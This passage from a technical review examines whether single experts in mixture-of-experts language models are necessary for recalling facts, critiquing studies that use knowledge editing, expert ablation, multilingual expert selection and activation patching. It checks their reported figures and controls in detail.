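Replacing a low-ranked expert may have much less effect on which experts later layers choose. Li and colleagues swapped OLMoE's eighth-ranked expert for the ninth-ranked, the tenth-ranked or even the last of the 64, and the pattern of influence between layers hardly changed. They attribute this to redundancy among the chosen experts. However, the pattern is an average over many tokens, so it could stay the same even if individual tokens went to different experts.

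### Evidence from knowledge editing

Research on knowledge editing shows how far changes in early experts can spread. Knowledge editing alters a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, made 1,000 such edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, using facts from CounterFact, and compared the experts that later layers chose before and after. Their measure is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

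$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}.$$

Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 7 reduced the overlap to 24 per cent in layers 11 to 20 and 30 per cent in layers 31 to 40. Each set has eight experts, so only three or four of the original eight still ran. The overlap was nearly as low for facts the edits were not meant to change (25 and 31 per cent).

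Gu and colleagues designed their method to avoid this by restricting each expert's edit so that the expert's output stays almost the same on a sample of other prompts. This keeps the inputs to later routers stable on those prompts. With the restriction, the overlap was 87 to 90 per cent, or about half an expert changed per set, compared with 73 or 74 per cent without it.

*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) reports 60 per cent overlap in early layers and 74 per cent in late layers for another editing method on the same model. Its figures for the older methods are identical to those of Gu and colleagues, so they are not an independent replication.

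The amount of change in routing did not closely match the loss of facts. Two of the older methods, FT-L (fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change) and UnKE, left similar average overlaps on unrelated facts, about 51 and 45 per cent. But the models scored 71 and 48 per cent respectively on a test of whether unrelated facts had survived, compared with 84 per cent before editing. The methods also change the experts' parameters in different ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of routing. It does suggest that counting changed experts is a poor substitute for testing the model's answers.

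These edits also disturb the model much more than one forced swap does, because they change parameters permanently and affect every token that passes through the edited experts.

### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate without changing experts. Researchers first studied this in dense models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed an attention layer while a model was recalling facts and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever token is most likely at that point. If an earlier layer stops promoting "Ottawa", such a layer suppresses it less, which restores part of its lost score without any new evidence about Canada.

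In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, in models of several families and sizes. The compensation varied greatly between prompts. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect of the head. Part of it came from the final normalisation and part from small groups of neurons that normally oppose the removed head.

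A later study suggests that much of this is not a response to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four dense models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much later units contributed to the right verdict. Within this range, the contribution of a unit was close to a straight line:

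$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda .$$

A unit with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight to the signal. If its own contribution is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, it opposes the right verdict by 1.0 in the untouched model and supports it by 0.5 once the signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like a response to the damage. Of the 81 later units tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the cases they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation.

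Freezing the routing stops later layers from compensating for a swap by choosing other experts. Components that offset the swap's effect would keep working, because the experts that contain them still run. If the model still answers "Ottawa" after a swap with frozen routing, later layers may therefore have made up for the loss of the original expert's contribution.

Direct tests of self-repair in mixture-of-experts models are scarce. Engmann and colleagues came close to one when they removed seven of the eight active experts in an early layer of OLMoE, and the model lost little accuracy in next-token prediction. Later layers may have repaired the damage, or the remaining expert may have been enough. There may also have been little to repair, because removing one expert changed the residual stream by only 0.004 on average in the first layer, compared with 0.170 in the last.

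A more direct test would measure how much each later layer adds to the logit difference in the untouched run, after the swap with free routing, and after the swap with frozen routing. If the later layers add more in favour of "Ottawa" than in the untouched run even when routing is frozen, the compensation comes from attention or from experts that were already running. If they do so only when routing is free, the compensation depends on the newly chosen experts.

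### Why the choice of layer matters

No router runs after a swap in the last layer at the final "of", so free and frozen routing must give the same result, which is a useful check on the code. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, and neither can recover a lost fact. A lost answer is therefore easiest to interpret here, but the test can't detect an expert that contributed earlier.

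After a swap in the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 47 later routers act at the same position. Each can repair or add to the damage, and a small disturbance can grow as it passes through them. Hu and colleagues correct for this growth by dividing each layer's effect on hard tokens by its effect on easy ones. However, Yoon and colleagues found that alternative routes made less difference to fragile tokens in the first layer than in the last.

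Swapping an expert at "Canada" affects even more routing decisions. If the swap is in layer 10 and each word is one token, attention can carry the change to all four later positions from layer 11 onwards. This alters the inputs to 185 routing decisions (37 layers at five positions), compared with 37 for a swap in the same layer at the final "of". Frozen routing has to fix the experts at all five positions, because routing changes at the later words can still change the answer if only the experts at "Canada" are fixed.

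## Do models lose facts when their experts are switched off?

Li and colleagues, who traced the Canada prompt in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, also switched off the experts that looked most important for each kind of fact. Switching off one expert usually changed the model's answers little, but switching off ten sometimes changed them a lot.

### Blocking the top one, five and ten experts

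Li and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral on 12 kinds of question, including countries' capitals, people's birthplaces and the inside colour of fruit. For each kind, they found the 100 neurons with the highest importance scores. Neurons are small units inside an expert that each add their own fixed vector to the expert's output. The routed experts were then ranked by how many of these 100 neurons they held. In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75 of the 100 belonged to shared experts, leaving only about 25 for ranking the routed ones.

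Li and colleagues then blocked the top expert, the top five and the top ten. They write that OLMoE's router selects alternative experts in this situation, so blocking seems to work like suppression, with runners-up filling the empty places. They measured the damage with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the rank of the right answer over $n$ prompts:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}.$$

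If the right answers to three prompts rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. It reaches 1 only if every right answer ranks first. The last three rows of the table show averages across all 12 kinds of question.

| Questions | Model | None blocked | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Capitals | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
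| Capitals | Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Languages of countries | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Languages of countries | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Languages of countries | Mixtral | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average of all 12 | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 12 | OLMoE | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 12 | Mixtral | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

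Blocking one expert lowered the average score by at most 0.03. The largest drop was for fruit colours in OLMoE, where the score fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The score rose in 8 of the 36 combinations of model and question type.

The text claims larger drops for OLMoE than the table shows. The abstract reports a 76 per cent drop on geographic questions, but the MRR for capitals fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24 per cent. Li and colleagues also write that blocking expert 56 in layer 13 causes a 30 per cent drop for OLMoE. That expert ranks first for both capitals and birthplaces, but blocking it left the capitals score at 1.00 and lowered the birthplaces score from 0.82 to 0.80.

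In one passage, Li and colleagues credit expert 48 in layer 21 of Qwen1.5-MoE with linking Canada to Ottawa, but in another they credit expert 20 in the same layer. Expert 48 ranks second for capitals, so blocking the top five experts removes it, yet the MRR for capitals only fell to 0.68. It fell to 0.40 when the experts ranked sixth to tenth were also blocked. Those five may matter more than their rank suggests, or they may have been compensating for the loss of the first five. Blocking only the sixth to tenth would help distinguish these explanations. The table doesn't support the claim that expert 48 is irreplaceable, although it gives an average over many capitals and the result for Ottawa could have been different.

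Li and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen experts, so some of the damage could come from blocking any ten experts. The MRR can also change a lot for no clear reason. On questions about the typical age of people in an occupation, blocking ten experts raised it from 0.22 to 0.36 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 0.35 to 0.58 in Mixtral. They attribute the Qwen rise to a starting score close to chance. The fall of 0.31 for capitals is larger than either rise, but most of the other changes in the Qwen model are not.

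In a different test, Li and colleagues removed experts from every layer at once. With its shared expert and all four routed experts running, Qwen1.5-MoE had the right answer among its ten most likely tokens for 85 per cent of prompts. This fell to 82 per cent with only the shared expert and the top-ranked routed expert in each layer, and to 4 per cent with the second-ranked routed expert in place of the top-ranked one. The second-ranked expert's lower gate weight may explain part of the drop to 4 per cent. Even so, the top-ranked experts of the 24 layers seem to be necessary as a group, although blocking any one expert usually changes little.

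### Finding experts by comparing languages

Bandarkar and colleagues chose experts by a different method, which came closer to targeting a single fact. A model may answer the same question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and an expert that runs more when the model is correct may be involved in recalling the answer. One of their questions asks which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*).

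The study used 783 questions, each in 12, 31 or 42 languages depending on the dataset. GLM-4.5-Air gave mixed results across languages on 482 of them and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 419. For each question and language, the study averaged every expert's gate weight over all the tokens of the prompt and the answer, counting zero wherever the expert didn't run. It then subtracted the expert's average for that language to get $x$, so that an expert wouldn't stand out merely for handling Romanian, for example.

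The next step was a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the languages where the model was right, $C$, with those where it was wrong, $W$. Leaving ties aside, it counts the pairs in which the expert ran more in the right language:

$$U = \bigl|\{(c, w) : c \in C,\ w \in W,\ x_c > x_w\}\bigr| .$$

Pairing each of the five languages with right answers with each of the seven with wrong answers gives 35 pairs. If the expert were unrelated to success, about half the pairs would favour the language with the right answer. At least 29 must favour it for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

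Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to exclude generalists, the experts that help with many questions. They left out the first and last few layers, which mostly process surface features of the language. They also left out any expert that ranked in the top 1 per cent by weight on more than 5 per cent of a dataset's questions, which removed about one expert in 20.

About 230 of the roughly 4,600 experts in the middle 36 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B could pass a 5 per cent test by chance. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore required a minimum difference between the median values of $x$ for languages with right answers and languages with wrong ones (0.005 for Qwen and 0.01 for GLM), and kept at most 25 experts per question. This left an average of 20 experts per question for 381 questions in GLM and 17 for 325 questions in Qwen, out of about 6,000 experts in each model.

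They then suppressed all of a question's experts together, so that the next-ranked experts replaced them, and asked the question again in every language. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

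Across both models, the loss is about 43 per cent, although Qwen's is below 40 per cent. GLM could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions in any language, and Qwen could no longer answer 38 of the 325.

The most important comparison is with experts selected for a different question. Those experts had passed the same statistical test, so they should share whatever the selection method favours in general. Switching off the question's own experts caused a larger drop, by 40.7 percentage points in GLM and 28.1 in Qwen. Differences this large make it unlikely that the method mainly finds experts for answering short factual questions in general.

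One weakness of this baseline is that experts found for a question about stone tools may rarely run on a question about a football club, and suppressing an expert that wasn't going to run changes nothing. A stricter comparison would be to suppress experts that ran as much as the identified ones on the same question, but equally often in languages where the model answered correctly and those where it answered incorrectly.

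The averages also include the tokens of the answer. When the model writes "Homo habilis" in some languages and something else in others, experts that process the words "Homo habilis" will run more in the successful cases. Some of the selected experts may therefore help the model write the answer after recalling it. Repeating the selection with the prompt tokens alone would show how much this matters. Bandarkar and colleagues do not claim that the experts store the fact, since an expert could be necessary for some other step in retrieving it.

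The method suppresses a whole set of experts at every token, so it can't isolate the effect of one expert or one token position. It also covers only facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others, because it needs failures for comparison. Suppression was markedly less effective when the model was right in more than 80 per cent of languages, and Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that such facts have more robust representations. The capital of Canada is probably one of them, so a loss rate of 35 or 48 per cent is likely to be too high for "Ottawa".

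In both models, more than half the correct answers stayed correct after suppression. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that the model reached some of these answers by another route, so the loss rate would underestimate the experts' importance. They cite as evidence the wrong answers that became right after suppression, 3.9 per cent of cases in GLM and 3.4 per cent in Qwen. But suppressing random experts produced nearly the same rates (3.9 and 3.2 per cent), so this evidence gives the argument little support, though redundancy of this kind would fit the results of Li and colleagues.

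The method doesn't strictly need several languages. On 250 of the questions, Bandarkar and colleagues used 11 English wordings instead of 31 translations. With the English wordings, the selected experts accounted for 34.5 per cent of right answers in GLM, down from 50.1 with the translations, and 18.2 per cent in Qwen, down from 34.5. English wordings resemble each other, so the models more often got all of them right or all of them wrong, which left fewer questions to compare.

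### Models built to keep their experts separate

Some researchers change the design of the model so that each expert has a more distinct job. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak use rank-1 experts, which are far simpler than ordinary ones:

$$E_i(u) = \phi(a_i \cdot u)\, b_i .$$

The expert measures how far its input points along one direction, $a_i$, applies a fixed function $\phi$ to that number, and adds the vector $b_i$ multiplied by the result. The prompt can therefore change only how much of $b_i$ the expert adds or subtracts, so converting $b_i$ into logits shows which words the expert promotes. One expert in layer 5 promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

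Removing a single expert can have a large effect in this model. On the earlier medical prompt, it cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. In a second test, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked one expert at a time so that the router couldn't choose it. Blocking an expert for words about time lowered the probability of those words by 33.7 per cent, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23.2 per cent. Also blocking up to 99 of the time expert's neighbours didn't lower the probability further, so blocking more experts does more damage only if the extra ones contribute to the prediction.

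Blocking two other experts, one for numbers and one for linking words such as "moreover", had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. The same problem undermines the random control. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer run for each token, so the random expert was almost certainly not running.

The intervention closest to forced routing changed the vector that the place-name expert adds but kept the expert's position and gate weight. This lowered the probability of place names by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones.

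These results come from a model with about 80 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. The prompts test likely continuations more than facts. Restricting an expert to one output vector also doesn't guarantee that it has one meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the words that each expert promotes and judged only about 15 per cent of the experts to be clear specialists.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose residual stream has 768 numbers. Each layer has 768 experts, and the router runs 38 of them per token. Every expert reads the whole residual stream but can change only one number in it, and no two experts in a layer change the same number. Zeroing one number in a layer's output is therefore the same as removing one expert.

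After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 71.5 per cent. At the last token, 722 experts are running across the 19 layers. Mankash and colleagues zeroed them one at a time and used the results to pick four related to numbers and measurement, each of which supports the next. Zeroing all four lowered the logit of "degrees" by 1.79. In 1,000 comparisons, they zeroed four other running experts from the same layers, and 95 per cent of the drops were below 0.148. This is a much better control than zeroing random experts that may be idle. However, they had picked the original four for their effects on this prompt, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not correct for this.

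Yet "degrees" remained the top prediction, and its probability fell only to 67.0 per cent. Mankash and colleagues conclude that the four experts are influential but not the model's only route to the answer. If only the logit of "degrees" had dropped by 1.79, its probability would have fallen to about 30 per cent. The actual fall corresponds to a drop of only 0.21 relative to the other tokens, so their logits must have fallen by nearly as much. This suggests that most of the 1.79 drop had little to do with the model's preference for "degrees" over other tokens. Measuring the difference between the logits of "degrees" and a plausible wrong answer would have avoided this problem.

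Mankash and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes, where they knew which cause produced each example. Each expert in their design could write to only four numbers, and zeroing these harmed predictions for fewer causes than zeroing a same-sized group in a standard mixture-of-experts model. In the standard model, every expert can write to those four numbers, so zeroing them doesn't remove an expert. The comparison shows that information has a more definite location in the new design, but it doesn't show how the two designs differ when each loses one expert.

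Separation made next-token prediction worse. The standard language model had a loss of 2.22 nats, against 2.417 with separation, so it typically gave the right next token about 22 per cent more probability. Part of this gap may come from its size, since it had a third more parameters and did 3.3 per cent more computation per token.

A third approach trains existing models to move chosen knowledge into experts that an operator can remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies this to hazardous knowledge. In Qwen3.5, the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The score for general knowledge fell much less, from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Extra training can evidently make knowledge depend on a removable set of experts, but this is weak evidence of where an ordinary model keeps its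 facts.

### One expert or a chosen set

In these experiments on ordinary mixture-of-experts models, removing one expert usually does little damage, while removing a well-chosen set does more. Engmann and colleagues' progressive removals in OLMoE fit this pattern, with the average damage in the last layer growing as they removed more experts.

There are exceptions. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) ranks experts by how much they contribute to arithmetic, then removes some and tests the model on school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, about 27 per cent of the total, lowered accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

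A few experts can also matter to nearly everything the model does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies such experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Removing them together makes the model repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. The paper identifies largely the same experts whether the text is English, Chinese, mathematics or code.

The damage depends on which neurons are removed, not only on how many, at least for broad skills. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares removing the 10 per cent of neurons most important for a subject with removing a random 10 per cent from the routed experts. The targeted removal gave the lower score in 94 of 96 comparisons. It reduced scores in mathematics and programming almost to zero, while random removal never lowered a score by more than 15.9 percentage points.

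Removing experts doesn't always confirm that they specialise. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tests six groups of 16 experts in the large language model Command A+. Each group seemed to specialise in a subject or language. The researchers chose the groups and the rules for judging them before removing any experts, and compared each group with about ten random ones. Most of the apparent specialisation disappeared, and the result depended on whether they measured task accuracy or the probability the model gave to various texts.

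Even a set of experts that passes the test may contain no single necessary expert, because its members can replace one another. Suppressing each member separately would show whether any one of them is necessary by itself. The sets that Bandarkar and colleagues found have at most 25 members, so this would take at most 25 more runs per question in each language.

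## Does putting an expert's output back restore the answer?

Causal tracing can also test a single expert. The researcher damages the model's information about the subject, puts back what one expert contributed in the intact run, and measures how far the logit difference recovers. This recovery is the rescue:

$$\text{rescue} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{damaged}} .$$

Suppose the true answer scores 4.0 higher than the foil in the intact run and 1.7 lower in the damaged run. If restoring one expert's output narrows the gap to 1.2, the rescue is 0.5, although the foil still scores higher.

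### Why a rescue can't show that an expert is necessary

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to illustrate the difference between sufficiency and necessity. The example also applies to two experts, A and B.

| What the model needs | Restore A alone in a damaged run | Disable A alone in an intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | Answer returns | Answer survives |
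| Both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Model loses the answer |

A rescue is evidence that an expert's output is sufficient to recover some of the answer, given whatever the damaged run still contains. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. If restoring expert A's output works, "only A supplies the answer" and "A and expert B each supply it" are in the same class. Restoring B as well, or disabling A in an intact run, would separate them.

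### Restoring one expert at a time

Lu and colleagues ran this test on CounterFact prompts with Mixtral and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was not trained for chat. The noise they added to the subject's tokens had three times the standard deviation of the model's whole embedding table. They left the rest of the prompt intact, so the model still had information about what kind of answer was needed.

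Their layer sweep, which restored whole layers at the final position, had selected layer 44 in Qwen and layer 19 in Mixtral. Within that layer, they restored one expert $e$ at a time by adding the vector

$$\delta_e = g_e E_e(u) - g_e^{*} E_e(u^{*})$$

to the layer's damaged output, where asterisks mark the damaged run. This exchanges the expert's damaged contribution for its intact one and leaves the other experts' contributions alone. If the router did not choose the expert in one of the runs, its contribution there counts as zero. An expert that ran only in the intact run is therefore added on top of the full set that ran in the damaged one, a combination that the router could never produce.

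The main comparison is specificity, which is the rescue from the chosen expert minus the average rescue from other experts that ran at the same place in the intact run. Lu and colleagues drew three such experts per fact in Qwen and one in Mixtral. The table gives averages on the 128 validation facts, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer and expert | Layer 44, expert 69 | Layer 19, expert 6 |
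| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 (0.752 to 1.053) | 0.457 (0.331 to 0.579) |
| Rescue from the chosen expert | 0.463 (0.344 to 0.590) | 0.099 (0.018 to 0.175) |
| Specificity | 0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

In Qwen, expert 69 accounted for 51.4 per cent of the layer's rescue, while the comparison experts recovered only about 0.06 each. Among the experts running in layer 44, it was the most helpful on 53 of the 115 facts for which Lu and colleagues could rank them.

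The recovery is also small compared with the damage. The noise lowered the logit difference by 5.7 on average. Restoring expert 69 recovered about 8 per cent of that loss, and restoring the whole layer recovered about 16 per cent. This helps explain why restoring the expert never brought a correct answer back to first place. Lu and colleagues also varied the noise from one to four times the standard deviation of the codes. The average damage rose from 1.3 to 6.0 and the recovery from expert 69 rose from 0.10 to 0.48, staying at about 8 per cent of the damage at every noise level.

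Restoring one expert's output in one layer may not fully recover the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, both one layer at a time and in groups of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers. The largest effect of restoring a group together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the largest sum of separate effects for the layers in a group. Restoring experts in several layers together might likewise recover more than the single-layer results suggest.

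### Ruling out simpler explanations

A rescue can come entirely from a drop in the foil's logit, with no rise in the true answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can happen when a patch merely damages the model further. In Qwen, restoring expert 69's output raised the true answer's logit by 0.394 and lowered the foil's by 0.069, so most of the rescue came from the true answer.

Expert 69 might also help by adding something useful to any factual prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this by inserting its patch from a different fact. The average rescue was −0.032, so the patch has to match the fact. However, the mismatched patches probably came mostly from other kinds of question. A stricter control would take the patch from the same kind of question, such as one about the location of a road in another state.

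Lu and colleagues also tested whether a high gate weight could explain expert 69's rescue. For each of 116 validation facts where expert 69 ran in the intact run, they compared it with the other running expert whose gate weight was closest. Expert 69 had a rescue of 0.513, and the matched expert had 0.054.

Two experts with similar gate weights can have patches of very different lengths, so Lu and colleagues shortened the longer patch in each pair to match the shorter one. This reduced expert 69's rescue to 0.239 and left the matched expert's almost unchanged at 0.051, so the difference shrank to 0.188 (0.119 to 0.259).

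They conclude that gate weight and patch size do not explain expert 69's advantage. The advantage survives both controls, but equalising the patch sizes removed about three fifths of it. An expert whose output changes a lot when the subject is damaged may contribute more to the answer, so a large patch isn't necessarily a flaw in the evidence. The size control shows that the direction of the patch matters as well as its size.

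The Qwen result also replicated on a larger set of facts. With looser filters and 512 facts per model, the same procedure chose expert 69 again, and its specificity was 0.380 on validation facts that were new to the study. The Mixtral result was weaker, with expert 6's specificity at −0.128 on the new facts and a confidence interval that included zero (−0.280 to 0.014).

### Which facts does expert 69 help with?

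Expert 69's effect depends heavily on what the prompt asks. These are the ten most common kinds of question among Qwen's validation facts.

| The prompt asks for | Facts | Rescue | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | 1.387 | 1.350 |
| Region or district | 6 | 1.240 | 1.160 |
| Country | 6 | 1.073 | 0.910 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 1.012 | 0.988 |
| Citizenship | 9 | 0.826 | 0.780 |
| Native language | 12 | 0.427 | 0.406 |
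| Continent | 6 | 0.292 | 0.312 |
| Language used | 6 | 0.198 | 0.163 |
| Playing position | 6 | 0.042 | −0.174 |
| Genre | 7 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

The top five kinds of fact concern cities, regions or countries, and account for 56 per cent of the total rescue despite making up only 31 of the 128 facts. Restoring expert 69 had almost no effect for genres and playing positions. Each row has at most 12 facts, so the exact order is unreliable, but the contrast between places and genres is large.

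In the intact runs, the router chose expert 69 at the final position for 228 of the 256 facts, whereas an average expert in Qwen would be chosen for 16. Expert 69 evidently runs at the end of most short factual prompts, including many where it contributes little to the answer.

The answer to the Canada prompt is also a place, so expert 69 would be a reasonable first candidate at the prompt's final "of". But the breakdown doesn't include capitals, and the continent questions show that the benefit varies among questions about places.

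### One expert or a pair in Mixtral

Mixtral's negative specificity does not rule out a specific expert elsewhere in layer 19, because few experts were eligible for selection. An expert had to run for at least 64 of the 128 discovery facts. With two experts per fact, there were 256 places, and expert 6 took 91 of them, so at most two other experts could have reached the threshold. An expert that ran for only a quarter of the facts would have been excluded, even if it mattered greatly for those facts.

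The comparison also includes facts for which expert 6 had no intact output to restore. Expert 6 was inactive in the intact run for 45 of the 128 validation facts, while the comparison expert was always active. Those 45 facts account for about 70 per cent of the shortfall. On the other 83, expert 6 trailed the comparison expert by only 0.081, or 0.062 when the patches were the same size. It did better than the comparison experts on native languages (by 0.206) and occupations (by 0.179), but worse on most of the other common kinds of question.

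Lu and colleagues then restored the outputs of both experts that Mixtral had chosen in the intact run. The rescue was 0.461, almost the same as the 0.457 from restoring the whole layer. This mainly checks the arithmetic, because the layer's output is the sum of the two experts' contributions.

To test whether the rescue was specific to the routed pair, they compared that pair with eight random pairs per fact, drawn from the other 27 possible pairs of the layer's eight experts. The routed pair's rescue was higher by 0.303 on average (0.217 to 0.385). They interpret this to mean that the rescue is specific to the routed pair, in contrast to the single expert in Qwen.

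However, most of the random pairs had little or nothing to restore. Under the patch formula, an expert that ran in neither run adds zero. If the noise leaves the chosen pair unchanged, 15 of the 27 alternatives contain neither of the running experts and the other 12 contain just one. If the two experts' effects simply add up, an average alternative recovers only 22 per cent of what the original pair does:

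$$\frac{6R_a + 6R_b}{27} \approx 0.22\,(R_a + R_b),$$

where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the separate rescues. The original pair would then lead by about 0.36 without any special cooperation between its members, which is more than the measured 0.303.

A fairer comparison covers the 70 facts for which the noise changed Mixtral's choice of experts, and its alternatives include only experts that ran in at least one of the two runs. The original pair still did better, by 0.176 (0.068 to 0.281), but each alternative could restore at most one of the two original experts. The results are good evidence that the layer's rescue comes from more than one expert. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the pair's combined effect exceeds the sum of the two experts' separate effects.

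### What happens when another expert takes over?

Lu and colleagues held the routing fixed and never ran a replacement expert, so the rescue of 0.463 does not show whether the ninth-ranked expert in layer 44 could have substituted for expert 69.

If replacing expert 69 in the intact run lowered the logit difference by as much as the average rescue raised it, the difference would fall by less than half a point. Every fact started with a difference of at least 1, so most answers would probably stay ahead. The drop could be larger or smaller, because the replacement expert adds its own output and the other experts would receive intact inputs.

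Expert 69 is late in the model, which also limits what restoring its output can show about where the fact comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component's intact output already reflects the intact components before it. By layer 44, attention and earlier experts may have put "Virginia" into the residual stream, and expert 69 may only strengthen it. Meng and colleagues likewise considered it unsurprising that restoring states just before the prediction had strong effects.

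Meng and colleagues also tested whether a restored state acts through later feed-forward steps. They restored the state at the subject's last token but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their damaged values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers depended much less on the later steps. The same test for expert 69 would restore its output while holding the feed-forward outputs of layers 45 to 47 to their damaged values. If the rescue disappeared, expert 69 would be working through later experts instead of raising the answer's logit directly.

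The type of damage can affect the result too. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had a peak effect two to five times larger after noise than after a replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and recommend replacing the subject where possible. They do not dismiss results from noise as illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the replacement produced the sharper peak.

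Lu and colleagues used noise throughout, with one random draw per fact. They tested different noise levels, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one level, but all the levels could share the same problem. A useful check would replace "Virginia State Route 33" with a road in another state and use that state as the foil.

### Forcing an expert on after suppressing attention

Li and colleagues came closer to forced routing in their study of the Canada prompt because they overrode the router's choice. In Qwen1.5-MoE, they first suppressed attention head 12 in layer 19, which they believed helped select the experts in the next layer. The average router probability of the top four experts fell by 54 per cent, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the right answers fell by 29 per cent. They then forced expert 59 in layer 20 to run regardless of its router score, and report that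 this "recovered 85% of the original MRR".

The most natural reading is that the score reached 85 per cent of its original value. If the head was still suppressed and the questions were the same, forcing the expert raised the score from 71 to 85 per cent of the original, recovering about half of the loss (14 of 29 points). The paper does not state outright that the head stayed suppressed, but it describes the result as a recovery despite disturbed earlier signals.

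Other missing details make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The paper doesn't specify which questions the test used, at which tokens the expert ran, what gate weight it received or which expert it displaced. It also includes no error bars and no comparison with forcing a different expert.

Suppressing the head may have weakened the routed experts as a group. In Li and colleagues' formulas, the model does not rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one, so a 54 per cent fall in those weights would cut the group's contribution roughly in half. Forcing almost any useful expert to run at a high weight might make up for some of that loss. Running several other experts at the same weight would show whether the effect was specific to expert 59.

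Li and colleagues also used a gradient-based method to trace how attention heads influence experts, and attributed 28 per cent of the experts' activation to specific heads. But in their example, a head in layer 22 influences an expert in layer 21. A later layer can't affect an earlier one at the same token, so either the example or the layer numbering must be wrong.

Expert 59 also ranked first for capitals in the blocking experiment, where blocking it alone did little damage. If the forcing experiment used similar questions, expert 59 could make up for much of the damage to attention even though the intact model hardly depended on it.

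## When does a changed answer show that the expert was necessary?

If the model normally answers "Ottawa" but answers "Toronto" when a different expert runs, the original expert was necessary relative to that one replacement. In a layer with many other experts, this can be a weak claim, because another replacement might have preserved the answer. If the answer stays "Ottawa", the original expert may still have supplied it in the normal run, even though the model can produce it without that expert.

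### Some, most or every replacement

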